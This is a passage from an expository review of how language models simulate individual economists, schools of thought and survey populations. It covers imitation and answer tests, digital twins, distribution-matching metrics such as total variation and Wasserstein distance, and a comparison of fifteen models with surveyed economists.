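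Helm and Dassori tested whether a simple classifier could tell from a reply which member the model was simulating. When the model was given only the member's biography, the classifier was right 13 percent of the time, against 6 percent by chance. Adding three retrieved statements raised this to 48 percent. The method doesn't seem to need a huge archive, since the member with the fewest statements (83) was the easiest to recognise.

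A recognizable reply may still express the wrong view, so a second test is more informative. Helm and Dassori ranked the simulated members from "hawks", who favor higher rates, to "doves", who favor lower ones, and compared the ranking with the members' reputations in the news. The rank correlation was 0.63, where 1 is a perfect match. Averaging the embeddings of everything each member had said gave the same correlation without simulating anyone. Unlike the averages, the simulation can respond to new conditions. Its replies followed the changes in rates from 2022 to 2025, but only when the prompts included current inflation, unemployment and interest rates.

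For a school of thought, the user must choose the texts, and the choice largely determines the answer. A search of Friedman's writings about low rates could return both his early case for steady money growth and his 2006 praise of Greenspan's discretion. Helm and Dassori handle this with a date filter, so that a simulated member draws only on statements that were public at the time. Their one-sentence summaries keep the position but may lose the argument for it.

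### Fine-tuning on a body of writing

Fine-tuning on an author's texts makes the model more likely to continue a passage as the author would. It needs far more text than a prompt does, and what the model learns depends on the training examples. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) reports fine-tuning GPT-4o on books by 30 living authors. Each example described the content of an excerpt and asked the model to write it in the author's style and voice. Because the content was given, the model practised how the author writes, not what the author would think. A model trained the same way on monetarist essays might explain its view of low interest rates in Friedman's style without being any more likely to agree with him.

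*Beyond Profile* (2025) describes a way to train a model on a writer's ideas as well as the writer's style. The model first gets further pre-training on the writer's essays. It is then trained to answer multiple-choice questions about what the essays argue, reply to questions about the writer's beliefs, and rewrite plain sentences in the writer's style. For a monetarist, the exercises could include a question about interest rates whose correct answer follows from an essay on inflation.

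Some evidence suggests that training text alone can change whose opinions a model favors. In *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026), researchers trained copies of the model Qwen3-8B on political text from either Wikipedia or Grokipedia, the AI-written encyclopedia of Elon Musk's company xAI. They recorded how often each copy adopted the views of the users it debated with. The original model and the Wikipedia copy were more receptive to users on the left, while the Grokipedia copy was more receptive to users on the right, especially the radical right. Because the experiment measured which users' views a model adopts, it is only indirect evidence about the opinions the model would state unprompted.

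Some researchers have fine-tuned a model on the works of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Even with a single author, it is hard to tell whether such a model thinks like him or only sounds like him. Training a model on one school's economics may also change its answers on other topics.

### Fine-tuning on survey answers

A developer who wants the spread of opinion in a group can train the model on survey percentages. Each exercise names a group and a question, and the model adjusts its probabilities towards the real shares. Suppose a survey had found that 70 percent of monetarists opposed keeping rates low, 20 percent were unsure and 10 percent were in favor. A common measure of the remaining mismatch is

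loss = sum over the answers of: real share × log(real share ÷ model's probability)

which is zero only when the model gives exactly 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10. This targets the spread directly and does nothing for the reasons.

*Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (2025) reports that such training brought a model's predictions 32 to 46 percent closer to the real answers than those of the best earlier methods, and that predictions also improved for groups, topics and survey series absent from the training data. Robbani describes the same work less favorably, as accurate on familiar surveys and weaker on others. Both can be true, since a model may beat the alternatives on a new survey and still do worse there than on the surveys it trained on.

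Training on data from people doesn't guarantee success either. Hu and colleagues tested Centaur, a version of Llama that its developers had fine-tuned on records of laboratory experiments. It scored 8.5 out of 100, while Llama with ordinary instruction training scored 16.6. But Centaur kept more of the original model's ability to predict answers to questions that divide people.

For schools of economics, the obstacle is a lack of data. A model trained on the poll responses that Gürdal and Torul collected could predict how elite economists' opinions divide, but not what monetarists think, because the polls don't record each economist's school.

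### When a label changes only the tone

A label changes only the tone when something else already determines the answer. GPT-4o's prompt included the central bank's press release and the latest figures, and a neutral biography added nothing that implied a different forecast. To change the answer, the conditioning has to supply something that implies a different one, such as a principle, a position on a related question or a record of past replies. The label "monetarist", unlike "economist interested in euro-area trade", can do this for the question about low rates because it is associated with a familiar argument.

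A user can check whether a persona changes a model's position or only its tone by having the model answer the same question as a monetarist, as a Keynesian and with no persona, then comparing the policies it recommends. Reversing the question tests whether the answers are consistent, since a simulated monetarist who opposes keeping rates low should not also oppose raising them. Even a clear difference between the replies doesn't show that they are faithful. To test that, the user needs some real monetarists' answers, to see whether the persona moves the model's answer closer to them, as in Robbani's measure.

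The form of the reply also affects accuracy. When Helm and Dassori asked their simulated committee members whether to raise, hold or cut rates, the votes matched the committee's real decision at 53 percent of the meetings from 2022 to 2025, only slightly better than the 47 percent from always guessing "hold". An index computed from the same members' written answers to the thirty policy questions was right at 69 percent. The written answers reflected differences in economic conditions that mostly disappeared when the model had to choose one of three words.

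## Sounding like an adherent and answering like one

Researchers test simulated people in two ways. In an imitation test, judges read replies from the simulation and from the real person, or from a real member of the group, and guess which is which. In an answer test, researchers ask both the same questions and measure how closely their answers agree. A simulated economist that used all of Milton Friedman's metaphors could do well on an imitation test while recommending policies that Friedman opposed. A simulation that replied only "agree" or "disagree" could match a living economist on every question, but judges who knew how that economist writes would still identify it as the simulation.

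Someone who wants policy advice mainly needs the answers to be right. But imitation tests are easier to run, and people may mistake a convincing imitation for a faithful one.

### The ideological Turing test

In the test that Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge converses with a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart. The ideological version came out of a quarrel between economists. Paul Krugman had told an interviewer that liberal or "saltwater" economists like him can explain what the other side would say because they listen to that side. He said that if someone fiercely anti-Keynesian is asked to explain a Keynesian argument, they "can't get it remotely right".

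Bryan Caplan, a libertarian economist, replied on Econlib in June 2011 that this was a claim people could test. He proposed putting himself in a chat room with five liberals who had doctorates in social science. Liberal readers would ask questions for an hour and then vote on who wasn't really a liberal. Krugman would do the same among five libertarians, with libertarian readers as judges. Caplan offered to bet that he would fool more voters. His reason was that everyone who takes a doctorate in economics at Princeton learns Keynesian theory, while few learn how libertarians differ from conservatives. (One reader complained that Caplan had cut Krugman's opening words, "In my experience with these things", which made the original claim sound more sweeping than it was.)

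Caplan called passing such a test a symptom of "objectivity and wisdom". His argument seems to run as follows:

1. Adherents who can ask whatever they like will notice if someone doesn't understand their view.
2. Anyone who fools them can therefore state the view as clearly and persuasively as they can.
3. Nobody can do that without understanding the view.
4. So anyone who passes the test understands the view.

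Caplan also argued that a position is less likely to be right if people who can explain it correctly still reject it. That doesn't matter for a simulation, which can be faithful to a false view. A simulation instead requires the further premise that anyone who understands a view knows what its adherents would answer. This is doubtful even for people. Someone could have understood monetarism perfectly in 2009 and still not known whether a given monetarist would side with Allan Meltzer, who feared severe inflation, or with Scott Sumner, who thought money was too tight.

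The economist Noah Smith attacked the third premise on his blog, Noahpinion, in 2014. He argued that an ideology has a limited stock of questions and answers, so an impostor can memorize them. His example was the Austrian school, a free-market tradition that starts from the axiom that humans act. If a judge asked why anyone must accept the axiom, Smith could paste in the Mises Institute's argument, from its website, that denying the axiom is itself an action, and change a few words to make it sound spontaneous. The passage made no sense to him, but he thought there was a decent chance that an Austrian judge would prefer it to the reply of a real believer who had memorized less.

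One of Smith's readers objected that almost any exam has the same weakness. Another pointed out that mathematics professors avoid it by changing a problem until memorized answers no longer fit. I agree with Smith about stock questions but with his readers about unfamiliar ones.

 

The objection applies more strongly to a language model, which has probably read that website and most of what the Austrians' critics wrote about it. A useful question for a simulated monetarist is therefore one that the textbooks don't settle.

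### When both sides pass

An experiment found little support for the first premise, that adherents can spot an impostor. Experimental History's *Both Democrats and Republicans can pass the Ideological Turing Test* describes how 902 American partisans each wrote at least 100 words explaining why they were a Democrat or a Republican. The researchers assigned the party at random, so about half of the writers were lying, and paid a bonus to those who convinced most readers. Another 746 partisans each read 16 of the statements and earned money for correctly guessing which were real.

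The readers did no better than chance, even on statements from their own party. Strong partisans were as good at faking as moderates, and confident readers were no more accurate than the rest. Yet a statistical model that classified the statements by their wording was right about 70 percent of the time, so the real and fake statements did differ in ways the readers missed.

This was a much easier test than Caplan's, because the readers saw one short statement and couldn't ask questions. Most Americans can list a few reasons for belonging to either party.

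The article also cites surveys in which Democrats underestimate how many Republicans think sexism exists, and Republicans overestimate how many Democrats want open borders. So partisans can apparently pass as members of the other party while misjudging how common some opinions are in it. The comparison is loose because the participants and questions differed. Experimental History also warns that some respondents exaggerate to express dislike, and that researchers tend to pick questions on which they expect large errors.

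### The Dennett experiment

*Creating a large language model of a philosopher* (Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser, 2023) describes an early imitation test of a simulated expert, from before ChatGPT. In March 2022, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on 15 books and 269 articles by Daniel Dennett, an American philosopher known for his work on consciousness and free will. Dennett supplied the texts and wrote answers to ten questions. The researchers then collected four answers to each question from the model. They cut these to about the length of Dennett's but never chose among them for quality.

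Twenty-five experts on Dennett's work tried to pick out his answer from the five given to each question. They were right 51 percent of the time. Guessing would have given 20 percent, and the researchers had expected at least 80 percent. Readers of a philosophy blog were right 48 percent of the time. Ordinary participants, most of whom had never heard of Dennett, were right 24 percent of the time, which is consistent with chance.

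Some of the experts' success came from a superficial clue. They did best on the questions about the philosophers David Chalmers and Jerry Fodor, whom Dennett called "Dave" and "Jerry", while the model mostly used surnames.

The model had learned Dennett's style without copying long passages. It used his habitual phrases more often than he did. Its answers contained about 3.8 different five-word strings from his works per hundred words, compared with about 2.4 in his own answers.

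The experiment didn't score whether the model took Dennett's positions, and the answers give mixed evidence on this. One question was whether we could ever build a robot that has beliefs. Dennett replied that today's smart machines don't have beliefs, because they aren't autonomous agents and can't act on them. Only five experts picked this answer, while eleven picked one in which the model claimed that some existing robots already have beliefs and desires. If the test had scored agreement with Dennett's reply, the model's answer would have been wrong. But Dennett later told the researchers that he wished he had added a sentence, since he did regard chess computers as very limited agents with beliefs about the position of the pieces. The model's answer was arguably closer to Dennett's books than his own answer was, so whether it was faithful depends on whether it is compared with his published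 views or with his reply that day.

Eleven experts preferred a machine answer on free will that called the question complex and distinguished types of freedom, but never stated whether people have free will. Eight picked Dennett's own answer, which said plainly that people do. An evasive answer can evidently pass for an expert's, but the experts gave only 1.2 out of 5 for resemblance to Dennett to a machine answer about animal suffering that likened treating animals humanely to treating a stone well.

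Schwitzgebel and colleagues stress that this was not a Turing test, because the judges couldn't ask follow-up questions. They assume that with such questions, experts would have identified the model reliably. GPT-3 is also several generations old, so the 51 percent result doesn't show what current models can do.

*TwinVoice* (Du, Guo and colleagues, 2025) gave models a person's earlier posts, messages or lines from a novel, and had them pick that person's real reply from four options. On a subset that people also attempted, GPT-5 was right 60 percent of the time, and a majority vote of human judges was right 66 percent of the time. Across the whole benchmark, models did best when the choice depended on vocabulary or opinions, and worst when it depended on tone or on remembering earlier exchanges, so style was not consistently easier than opinions. However, recognizing someone's opinion among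 four options is easier than working out what they would think about something new.

### Digital twins of ordinary people

In this research, a digital twin is a model that receives extensive records of one real person and answers as that person. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) tested how closely such twins' answers match those of the people they simulate. They built each twin by putting one American's answers to more than 500 questions about personality, reasoning, economic preferences and background into GPT-4.1's prompt. Then they invited the same people to 19 new studies, and 1,784 took part. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share a news article or apply for a job, and each twin answered the same questions as its human counterpart.

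The researchers measured accuracy as:

accuracy = 1 − (average distance between the twin's answer and the person's ÷ length of the scale)

If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 0.833. Another measure, the correlation between the twins' answers and the people's, shows whether the twins rank people in the right order.

| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
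|---|---|---|
| None (random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| None (the model's default answers) | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic traits | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Accuracy was 0.748, only modestly above the 0.629 that random answers score. Adding the 500 answers to the demographic traits raised accuracy by only 0.002, a difference consistent with chance, but it raised the correlation more. Suppose two people of similar background answer 2 and 4. Twins built from demographics might both answer 3, while twins built from the full record might answer 3 and 5. Each twin is still wrong by one point, but the second pair is in the right order. A simulation of a central bank committee could likewise correctly rank one member as the most hawkish and still get that member's vote wrong.

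Peng and colleagues then looked for systematic errors and found five:

- **Too little individuality.** Twins stayed closer to the model's default answers (an average distance of 0.175) than to their own humans' answers (0.252).
- **Stereotyping.** They were closer still to twins built from demographics alone (0.132), despite all the extra information.
- **Unequal accuracy.** Twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics.
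- **Ideological bias.** They trusted other people more than their humans did, and were more accepting of hiring by algorithm.
- **Excessive rationality.** They knew facts that their humans didn't, and avoided some common errors of judgment.

In an exception to the last of these, the twins showed a strong tendency to stick with a default option in a classic published experiment, but not in a newly designed one. This is probably because the model's training data included descriptions of the classic result.

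Earlier research on digital twins reported much higher figures, 85 and 88 percent. Those figures divide a twin's accuracy by how consistently people repeat their own answers. The adjustment is reasonable because a twin shouldn't be expected to match people's answers better than they do themselves when asked again. But neither figure measures how much of the accuracy comes from the personal data, so the comparison with an uninformed model is useful.

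The weak correlations are not entirely due to the language model. Peng and colleagues also trained a conventional statistical model on the same personal data plus up to 650 people's real answers to each new question, and its correlation stayed below 0.29. Five hundred survey answers may contain little information about whether someone will share a particular article. An economist's published work should reveal more about their views on monetary policy, so these results can't be applied directly to simulated experts.

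### Members of Congress, judges and scholars

Members of Congress state their opinions publicly, and their votes can be used to check a simulation. Helm, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a digital twin of U.S. Congress*, gave a small Llama model access to members' past tweets and had it complete new ones from their first 20 characters. For 16 of 100 members, a classifier could separate the model's tweets from real ones no better than it could separate two batches of the member's real tweets.

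The researchers then predicted votes on 13 bills. They asked the simulated members twenty questions about each bill, mapped the members by their replies, and predicted that each would vote like their nearest neighbors. The median accuracy was 0.87, compared with 0.62 when they built the map from the members' real tweets. But on some bills, assuming that everyone voted with their party was more accurate. The method also requires knowing how other members voted on the same bill, and the researchers didn't ask the simulated members how they would vote. The result shows that the simulated replies contain information about votes, which is a weaker result than simulated members correctly saying how they would vote.

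Few studies seem to test a simulated judge, scholar or economist against what that person went on to say. Researchers have simulated Daron Acemoglu, John Cochrane and Emmanuel Saez by name, but judges are especially easy to test because they must rule one way or the other. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (Zheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) simulated eleven justices of the US Supreme Court. Models read each justice's earlier opinions and summarized them on fourteen scales, such as whether the justice follows a law's text or its purpose. A model then predicted the ruling in a later case from this profile and the facts of the case, without the justice's name.

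Each case had one majority opinion and one dissent that gave opposite answers, so a model without a profile would be right exactly half the time. With profiles, ten models averaged 61.7 percent, and the best, Gemini 3.7 Flash, reached 71.2 percent. Most of the gain remained when the researchers removed the conservative-to-liberal scale, so politics alone doesn't explain it.

The average combines very different results for majority opinions and dissents. The models were right on 82.9 percent of majority opinions but only 40.6 percent of dissents. Without a profile, they had sided with the majority about nine times in ten, probably because they remembered many of the outcomes. The profiles moved their answers toward the dissenters' views, but usually not far enough. The digital twins similarly stayed close to the default answer. This is worrying for anyone who wants to simulate an expert precisely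 because that expert disagrees with the majority. All the cases dated from June 2025 or earlier, so the models' memory of the outcomes may also have inflated their scores on majority opinions.

Models that simulate scholars have done worse at predicting someone's next research idea, which is surely harder than predicting their view on interest rates. In *Can Large Language Models Simulate Human Cognition Beyond Behavioral Imitation?*, Gu, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected the papers of 217 AI researchers and had models work out how each would approach a more recent topic. Three doctoral students graded a sample of the results, though they agreed with each other only moderately. When GPT-5.1 had a researcher's earlier papers on other topics, the graders thought it had carried over that person's way of thinking in 2 percent of cases and merely imitated the earlier work in 51 percent. An automatic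 grader also found its output no closer to the researcher's real text than when it had no papers (3.62 and 3.64 out of 5).

A simulation can also fail by being too orthodox. *Judge AI* (2026) repeated experiments in which judges had decided cases, using a language model instead. The model applied precedent more accurately than the judges had, and its decisions closely resembled those of law students. This is a good result for a model meant to apply the law as written, but it makes the model a poor simulation of what judges do.

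### A monetarist who passes one test and fails the other

The same could happen with a school of economics. Imagine an economist, Anna Reed, who has written monetarist commentary for thirty years, and a model that retrieves passages from her articles. Five monetarists who know her work each read ten pairs of short replies, one by Reed and one by the model. They identify hers in 25 of the 50 comparisons, the number expected from guessing, so the model passes the imitation test.

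In one of the questions, inflation is 3 percent and money growth has just slowed to 1 percent a year. Forecasters expect money growth to stay there over the coming year, while velocity holds steady and output grows by 2 percent. The question is whether the central bank should keep interest rates low to support growth. The model answers no, on the grounds that inflation is always a monetary phenomenon, that policy works with long delays, and that central bankers made this mistake in the 1970s. Reed has written all three many times, and four of the five judges think she wrote the reply.

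Reed herself answers yes. If the forecasts are right, the quantity equation implies that prices will fall by about 1 percent over the coming year. She thinks the 3 percent inflation reflects faster money growth in the past, and that higher rates now would risk a slump. She reached her answer by applying her doctrine's reasoning to the figures, whereas the model only used the doctrine's slogans.

When the researchers reduce each of the ten replies to a yes or no, the model's answers match Reed's on five questions. Always recommending tighter money would match hers on six. The judges might have caught the problem if, like Caplan's judges, they had been able to ask their own questions, such as how money growth of 1 percent would affect inflation next year.

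## Measuring whether the spread of opinion is right

Researchers can check a simulated Anna Reed one answer at a time, because the real Reed gives a single answer to each question, but members of a group of economists may give many different answers. The simplest method is to compare only the modal (most common) answer, which on a contested question ignores most of what the group thinks.

Suppose the first row of this table shows how real economists respond to a statement, and the second shows how a simulated panel responds. The running totals add the percentages from left to right.

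| | Strongly agree | Agree | Uncertain | Disagree | Strongly disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real economists | 10% | 35% | 30% | 20% | 5% |
| Simulated economists | 0% | 80% | 15% | 5% | 0% |
| Difference | 10 | 45 | 15 | 15 | 5 |
| Real, running total | 10% | 45% | 75% | 95% | 100% |
| Simulated, running total | 0% | 80% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| Difference | 10 | 35 | 20 | 5 | 0 |

"Agree" is the modal answer in both panels, so the simulation would get a perfect score on a test that compared only modal answers. But a finance minister who relied on it would expect near-consensus, when 55 percent of the real economists are uncertain or disagree. The modal answer can also change when opinion has hardly shifted. In a panel of forty with the real economists' split, 14 agree and 12 are uncertain, so the modal answer would change if two economists moved from "agree" to "uncertain".

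The alternative is to make the whole distribution the target, so that the simulation has to get every percentage right.

### Two distances

Total variation distance adds up the differences between the percentages and halves the sum, because every economist missing from one answer is a surplus in another:

total variation distance = ½ × sum over the answers of |real share − simulated share|

= ½ × (10 + 45 + 15 + 15 + 5) = 45%

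The Wasserstein distance also counts how far apart the answers are on the scale. For answers in a fixed order, it is the sum of the differences between the running totals:

Wasserstein distance = sum over the answers of |real running total − simulated running total|

= 0.10 + 0.35 + 0.20 + 0.05 + 0 = 0.70 scale steps

In a simulated panel of 100 economists, 45 who answered "agree" would have to change their answers to match the real split. Ten would move one step to "strongly agree", 15 one step to "uncertain", 15 two steps to "disagree" and 5 three steps to "strongly disagree". That makes 70 steps, or 0.70 per panel member.

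Total variation distance ignores the order of the answers. If every real economist strongly agreed with a statement, the distance would be 100 percent both for a simulation in which everyone agreed and for one in which everyone strongly disagreed. The Wasserstein distances would be 1 step and 4 steps. However, the Wasserstein distance treats all steps as equally large. It also requires every answer to have a place on the scale, which "no opinion", 18 percent of the responses that Gürdal and Torul collected, does not have.

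Many studies instead report the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no answer in common. Chae, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Cultural Divergence Preservation* that this measure also ignores the order of the answers. They found that simulated countries can score comparatively well on such measures while differing from each other much less than the real countries do. In the example, the loss that developers minimize when they fine-tune on survey answers would be infinite, because the simulation assigns zero probability to "strongly agree", which 10 percent of the economists chose.

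A distance of zero is unrealistic if the target is a whole profession. Forty economists drawn at random from a profession divided as in the table would typically differ from it by about 12 percent in total variation, through chance alone. In *BehaviorBench*, Huang, Xie and colleagues (2026) estimate a floor of this kind for economic games and personality surveys by resampling the human answers. On average, even the best model on each task had a Wasserstein distance 4.6 times the floor.

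### Three ways to get percentages from a model

A user can give a model the same prompt many times and count how often it gives each answer. Another approach is a persona panel, in which the model answers once as each of many different people. The user can also ask the model directly what percentage of American economists would choose each option.

Repeated sampling mostly measures how sure the model is of its own choice, not how much people disagree. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) describes 300 requests for Llama 3.3 70B to name one destination for travelers leaving Indianapolis airport. The model named only two destinations in total, but gave about 35 when asked once for a list with percentages. The stated percentages were more varied, but this result doesn't show that they match where people fly.

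Collecting more simulated answers doesn't help if the model's average is wrong. In *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, Huang, Wu and Wang (2025) give an example in which 40 percent of real people would say yes and the model says yes 60 percent of the time. After about 18 answers from the model, the confidence interval is so narrow that it excludes the true figure.

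Researchers can skip the sampling by reading the probabilities that the model assigns to the answer letters. Hu and colleagues compared these with percentages the models stated in their answers. The stated percentages were closer to the human answers for every post-trained model they tested, and in many cases the letter probabilities were far worse than giving every option the same probability. Letter probabilities worked reasonably well for base models.

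A model given different personas may still produce nearly identical answers. The 2,368 simulated experts in Iadisernia and Camassa's test hardly differed in their inflation forecasts. Stronger models don't necessarily fix this. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026) compares simulated participants with real ones in 15 social science studies. Three frontier models distorted the results more than a smaller Qwen model did, and in one study all their simulated participants in the same experimental condition gave the same answer. Chiron, a model fine-tuned on other human studies, had an average error of 0.076, compared with 0.125 to 0.164 for the other models.

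More detailed personas help less than one might expect. In *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation*, Lee, Perelli and colleagues (2026) had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write personas from people's film reviews, shopping records or answers to unrelated surveys. They then combined two of the methods: they had 30 personas each state percentages and averaged the results. On the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, personas based on shopping differed from the real groups by 16.3 percent in total variation, compared with 15.1 percent for prompts that gave only one trait, such as "You are male". Personas built from answers to other questions in the same survey did better, especially when there were many answers.

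Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, compared persona panels with stated percentages directly and found no consistent advantage for the panels. They express accuracy as the number of randomly chosen real people whose answers would be equally accurate:

worth = average variance of one person's answer ÷ average squared error of the simulation

On a single question, the variance is the sum of share × (1 − share) over the answers, and the squared error is the sum of the squared differences between real and simulated shares. In the economists' example these are 0.735 and 0.26. Dividing the first by the second shows that the simulated panel would be worth about three real economists. Bang and colleagues average over many questions, because one question isn't enough to judge a simulator. By this measure, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol was worth 20.3 people when it stated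 percentages and 16.0 when it answered as sixteen personas. For Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 the figures were 23.2 and 22.0. For the small Qwen3.5-9B they were 7.0 and 7.5, but the first of these came from adjusted letter probabilities instead of stated percentages. Sixteen personas is a small panel, and a larger one might do better.

Asking a current assistant for percentages seems to be about as accurate as using a persona panel, or more accurate, and it takes less compute. But the model is then predicting a survey result, so the user doesn't get simulated individual economists or their reasons. These tests also all used ordinary people, so they don't show how well a model can estimate the percentages for economists.

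### SimBench and newer scores

SimBench, the test by Hu and colleagues, turns total variation distance into a score:

score = 100 × (1 − model's distance from the real answers ÷ distance of equal percentages from the real answers)

Giving each of the five answers 20 percent would be 25 percent away from the economists in the table. The simulated panel is 45 percent away, so it scores 100 × (1 − 45/25) = −80. It has the right modal answer, yet a user with no information at all would have done better. (SimBench actually divides by the average distance for the whole dataset, because the formula fails on a question that splits people evenly.)

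The 20 datasets include opinion surveys, moral dilemmas, gambles, personality tests and factual quizzes, with participants from more than 130 countries. Hu and colleagues took up to 500 questions from each, for a total of 7,167 questions about whole populations. Another 6,343 cases each concern one group, such as people aged 30 to 49.

The best of 45 models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.80. Most scored below 20, and ten scored below zero. Letting a model reason before answering made little difference. Models did best on ordinary opinion questions, and the top scores on American ones reached about 60. They did worse on choices such as whether to take a gamble. On belief in conspiracies, even the best models often did worse than if they had given every answer an equal percentage. Statements about economic policy are most like the opinion questions, which is mildly encouraging.

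Hu and colleagues compared 13 base models with their post-trained versions and sorted the questions by entropy, a measure of how evenly people's answers are spread, from 0 when everyone agrees to 1 when all options are equally popular. Post-training raised scores by up to 40 points where people agreed, but the benefit shrank as disagreement grew, and above about 0.8 post-training made the predictions worse. The economists in the table have an entropy of 0.89, which is in that range. The two sets of scores aren't perfectly comparable, because the base models' scores came from letter probabilities and the post-trained models' from stated percentages.

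Models scored lower when they predicted a specified group instead of everyone, with drops ranging from 1.3 points for DeepSeek-V3 to 4.6 points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning. A loss of several points is substantial when the best overall score is 41.

There seem to be no published SimBench scores for the newest models. *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior*, from November 2026, still gives 40.80 as the best score. But Bang and colleagues tested sixteen mostly newer models on 961 older survey questions, nearly all from SimBench. Guessing equal percentages for every answer was as accurate as asking 4.4 people, while GPT-6 Astra was as accurate as asking 21 and Claude Fable 5.2 as asking 23. Fable's root-mean-square error was therefore about 56 percent smaller than that of equal percentages. That suggests progress since Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but SimBench measures error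 differently and covers more than surveys. On 250 poll questions from October and November 2026, after the models were trained, Fable was as accurate as asking 49 people. Most of these polls were American or Western European, and every model did better on those populations.

Predicting the opinions of groups within a population is still difficult. In American polls, Fable's predictions for twenty groups, such as young people or Republicans, were on average as accurate as a poll of 27 group members. Assuming that every group has the same opinions as the whole country was as accurate as a poll of 15, but for men and women this assumption was more accurate than Fable, matching a poll of 179 people compared with Fable's 34. When the prompt included the real national result, Fable's average rose to 163. Someone simulating a school of economics could likewise include the result for all economists,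 if a poll exists, and ask only how the school differs.

*Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?* (Ziems, Held and colleagues, 2026) predicts that opinion simulation will keep improving as developers train models with more computing power, but more slowly for populations that are rare in English web text.

### Matching each question, and matching the pattern

SimBench scores every question separately, and so do Bang and colleagues. A simulation could be perfect by this standard and still combine the answers wrongly. Suppose that half of 100 economists support a fiscal stimulus and half support a higher minimum wage:

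| | Real economists | Simulated economists |
|---|---|---|
| Support both | 40 | 25 |
| Support only the stimulus | 10 | 25 |
| Support only the minimum wage | 10 | 25 |
| Support neither | 40 | 25 |

Support for each policy is 50 percent in both the real and simulated panels, so the distance on each question is zero. But the distance between their joint distributions, which give the share of economists with each combination of answers, is 30 percent. A government using the simulated panel would estimate that 25 percent of economists back both policies, when 40 percent do. The real economists in this example are divided along a scale from intervention to free markets, much as Van Gunten and colleagues found, but the simulated ones are not.

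Percentages stated one question at a time don't show how often people give particular combinations of answers. A user could ask the model for the percentage for each combination, but ten questions with five possible answers each have 9,765,625 combinations. A persona panel produces a joint distribution if each persona answers every question, so it may be worth using even where its percentages are less accurate.

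*How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026) suggests that matching people's attitudes doesn't guarantee matching how those attitudes relate to behavior. Simulated computer users scored an average of 66 out of 100 on the first test and 59 on the second. On the second, models tended either to preserve a relationship well or to lose it altogether, so the average doesn't describe a typical result. Whether simulated economists' answers fit together as real economists' answers do is a question of worldview coherence.

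### Calibration of stated confidence

A simulated expert can also report how confident it is. Stated confidence is calibrated if answers are right as often as the confidence implies, so that 80 percent of the answers given with 80 percent confidence are right. The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts answers into groups with similar confidence:

expected calibration error = sum over the groups of (group's share of all answers) × |share right − average confidence|

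Suppose a model gives 60 answers with 90 percent confidence, of which 42 are right, and 40 answers with 60 percent confidence, of which 24 are right. The calibration error is 0.6 × |0.70 − 0.90| + 0.4 × |0.60 − 0.60| = 0.12, all of it from overconfidence in the first group. The result depends somewhat on how the researcher groups the answers. A low error doesn't make the answers useful. A model that gave 50 percent confidence to every yes-or-no answer and was right half the time would have an error of zero.

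A simulation of Anna Reed is right if it gives the answer Reed gave, even if she was mistaken, whereas an inflation forecast is right if it comes true. These standards can conflict when Reed is overconfident, because a faithful simulation has to report her excessive confidence. The model's own confidence that it has matched her should still be calibrated. The ratings from 1 to 10 on the Clark Center's panels are not probabilities, so expected calibration error doesn't apply to them directly, but researchers can compare simulated and real ratings as they would any other answers.

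Stated percentages also need a margin of error, which can be calibrated in a similar sense. When Bang and colleagues treated Fable's estimates as if they came from a poll of 23 people, the 95 percent intervals contained 96 percent of the published figures. That is excellent calibration on average, but a tenth of the questions accounted for half of the squared error. Checking whether models agreed wouldn't have revealed those questions, because when Fable's estimate was off by more than five points, the second-best model erred in the same direction 93 percent of the time.

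## Simulated economists compared with surveyed economists

A model that predicts the opinions of voters well may still predict those of economists badly. The largest test on economists is *Silicon Experts* (March 2026), in which Gürdal and Torul of Boğaziçi University compared the answers of 15 language models with those of 179 economists, taken from the Clark Center's archive.

### Fifteen models and one prompt

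They chose three models each from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek. Each model received 885 statements from the polls and a short instruction to answer as an expert academic economist. It had to pick one of the panel's five answers, give its reasons in a sentence or two, and rate its confidence from 1 to 10. It could not reply "no opinion". An answer counted as a match if it was the most common answer among the panelists who expressed an opinion.

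| | Matches the modal answer | Within one step of it | Correlation with the economists' mean answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 64.6% | 95.4% | 0.75 |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.6% | 96.4% | 0.73 |
| GPT-4o | 61.4% | 93.0% | 0.66 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 58.9% | 96.6% | 0.75 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 56.8% | 88.9% | 0.58 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 51.6% | 85.1% | 0.65 |
| Grok 4.1 | 45.2% | 78.0% | 0.66 |
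| Average real economist | 52.4% | – | – |

The other eight models scored between 54.8 and 61.2 percent. Newer models weren't clearly better at matching. GPT-4o beat the later GPT-5.1, and Claude 3 Haiku, a small and much older model, was only two points behind Claude Sonnet 4.6. The correlations improved more, which means the newer models were better at distinguishing statements economists accept from those they reject.

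Gürdal and Torul don't report a baseline match rate for a respondent who answered "agree" to everything. Such a respondent would match fairly often, because "agree" is the economists' most frequent answer. The models did better than this baseline in one respect, since their answers correlated with the economists' and a constant answer can't.

### The missing "strongly agree"

The models almost never used the top of the scale. The table's middle column excludes economists who gave no opinion, to make it comparable with the models' column.

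| | All economists | Economists with an opinion | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly agree | 13.1% | 16.0% | 0.1% |
| Agree | 33.3% | 40.6% | 59.9% |
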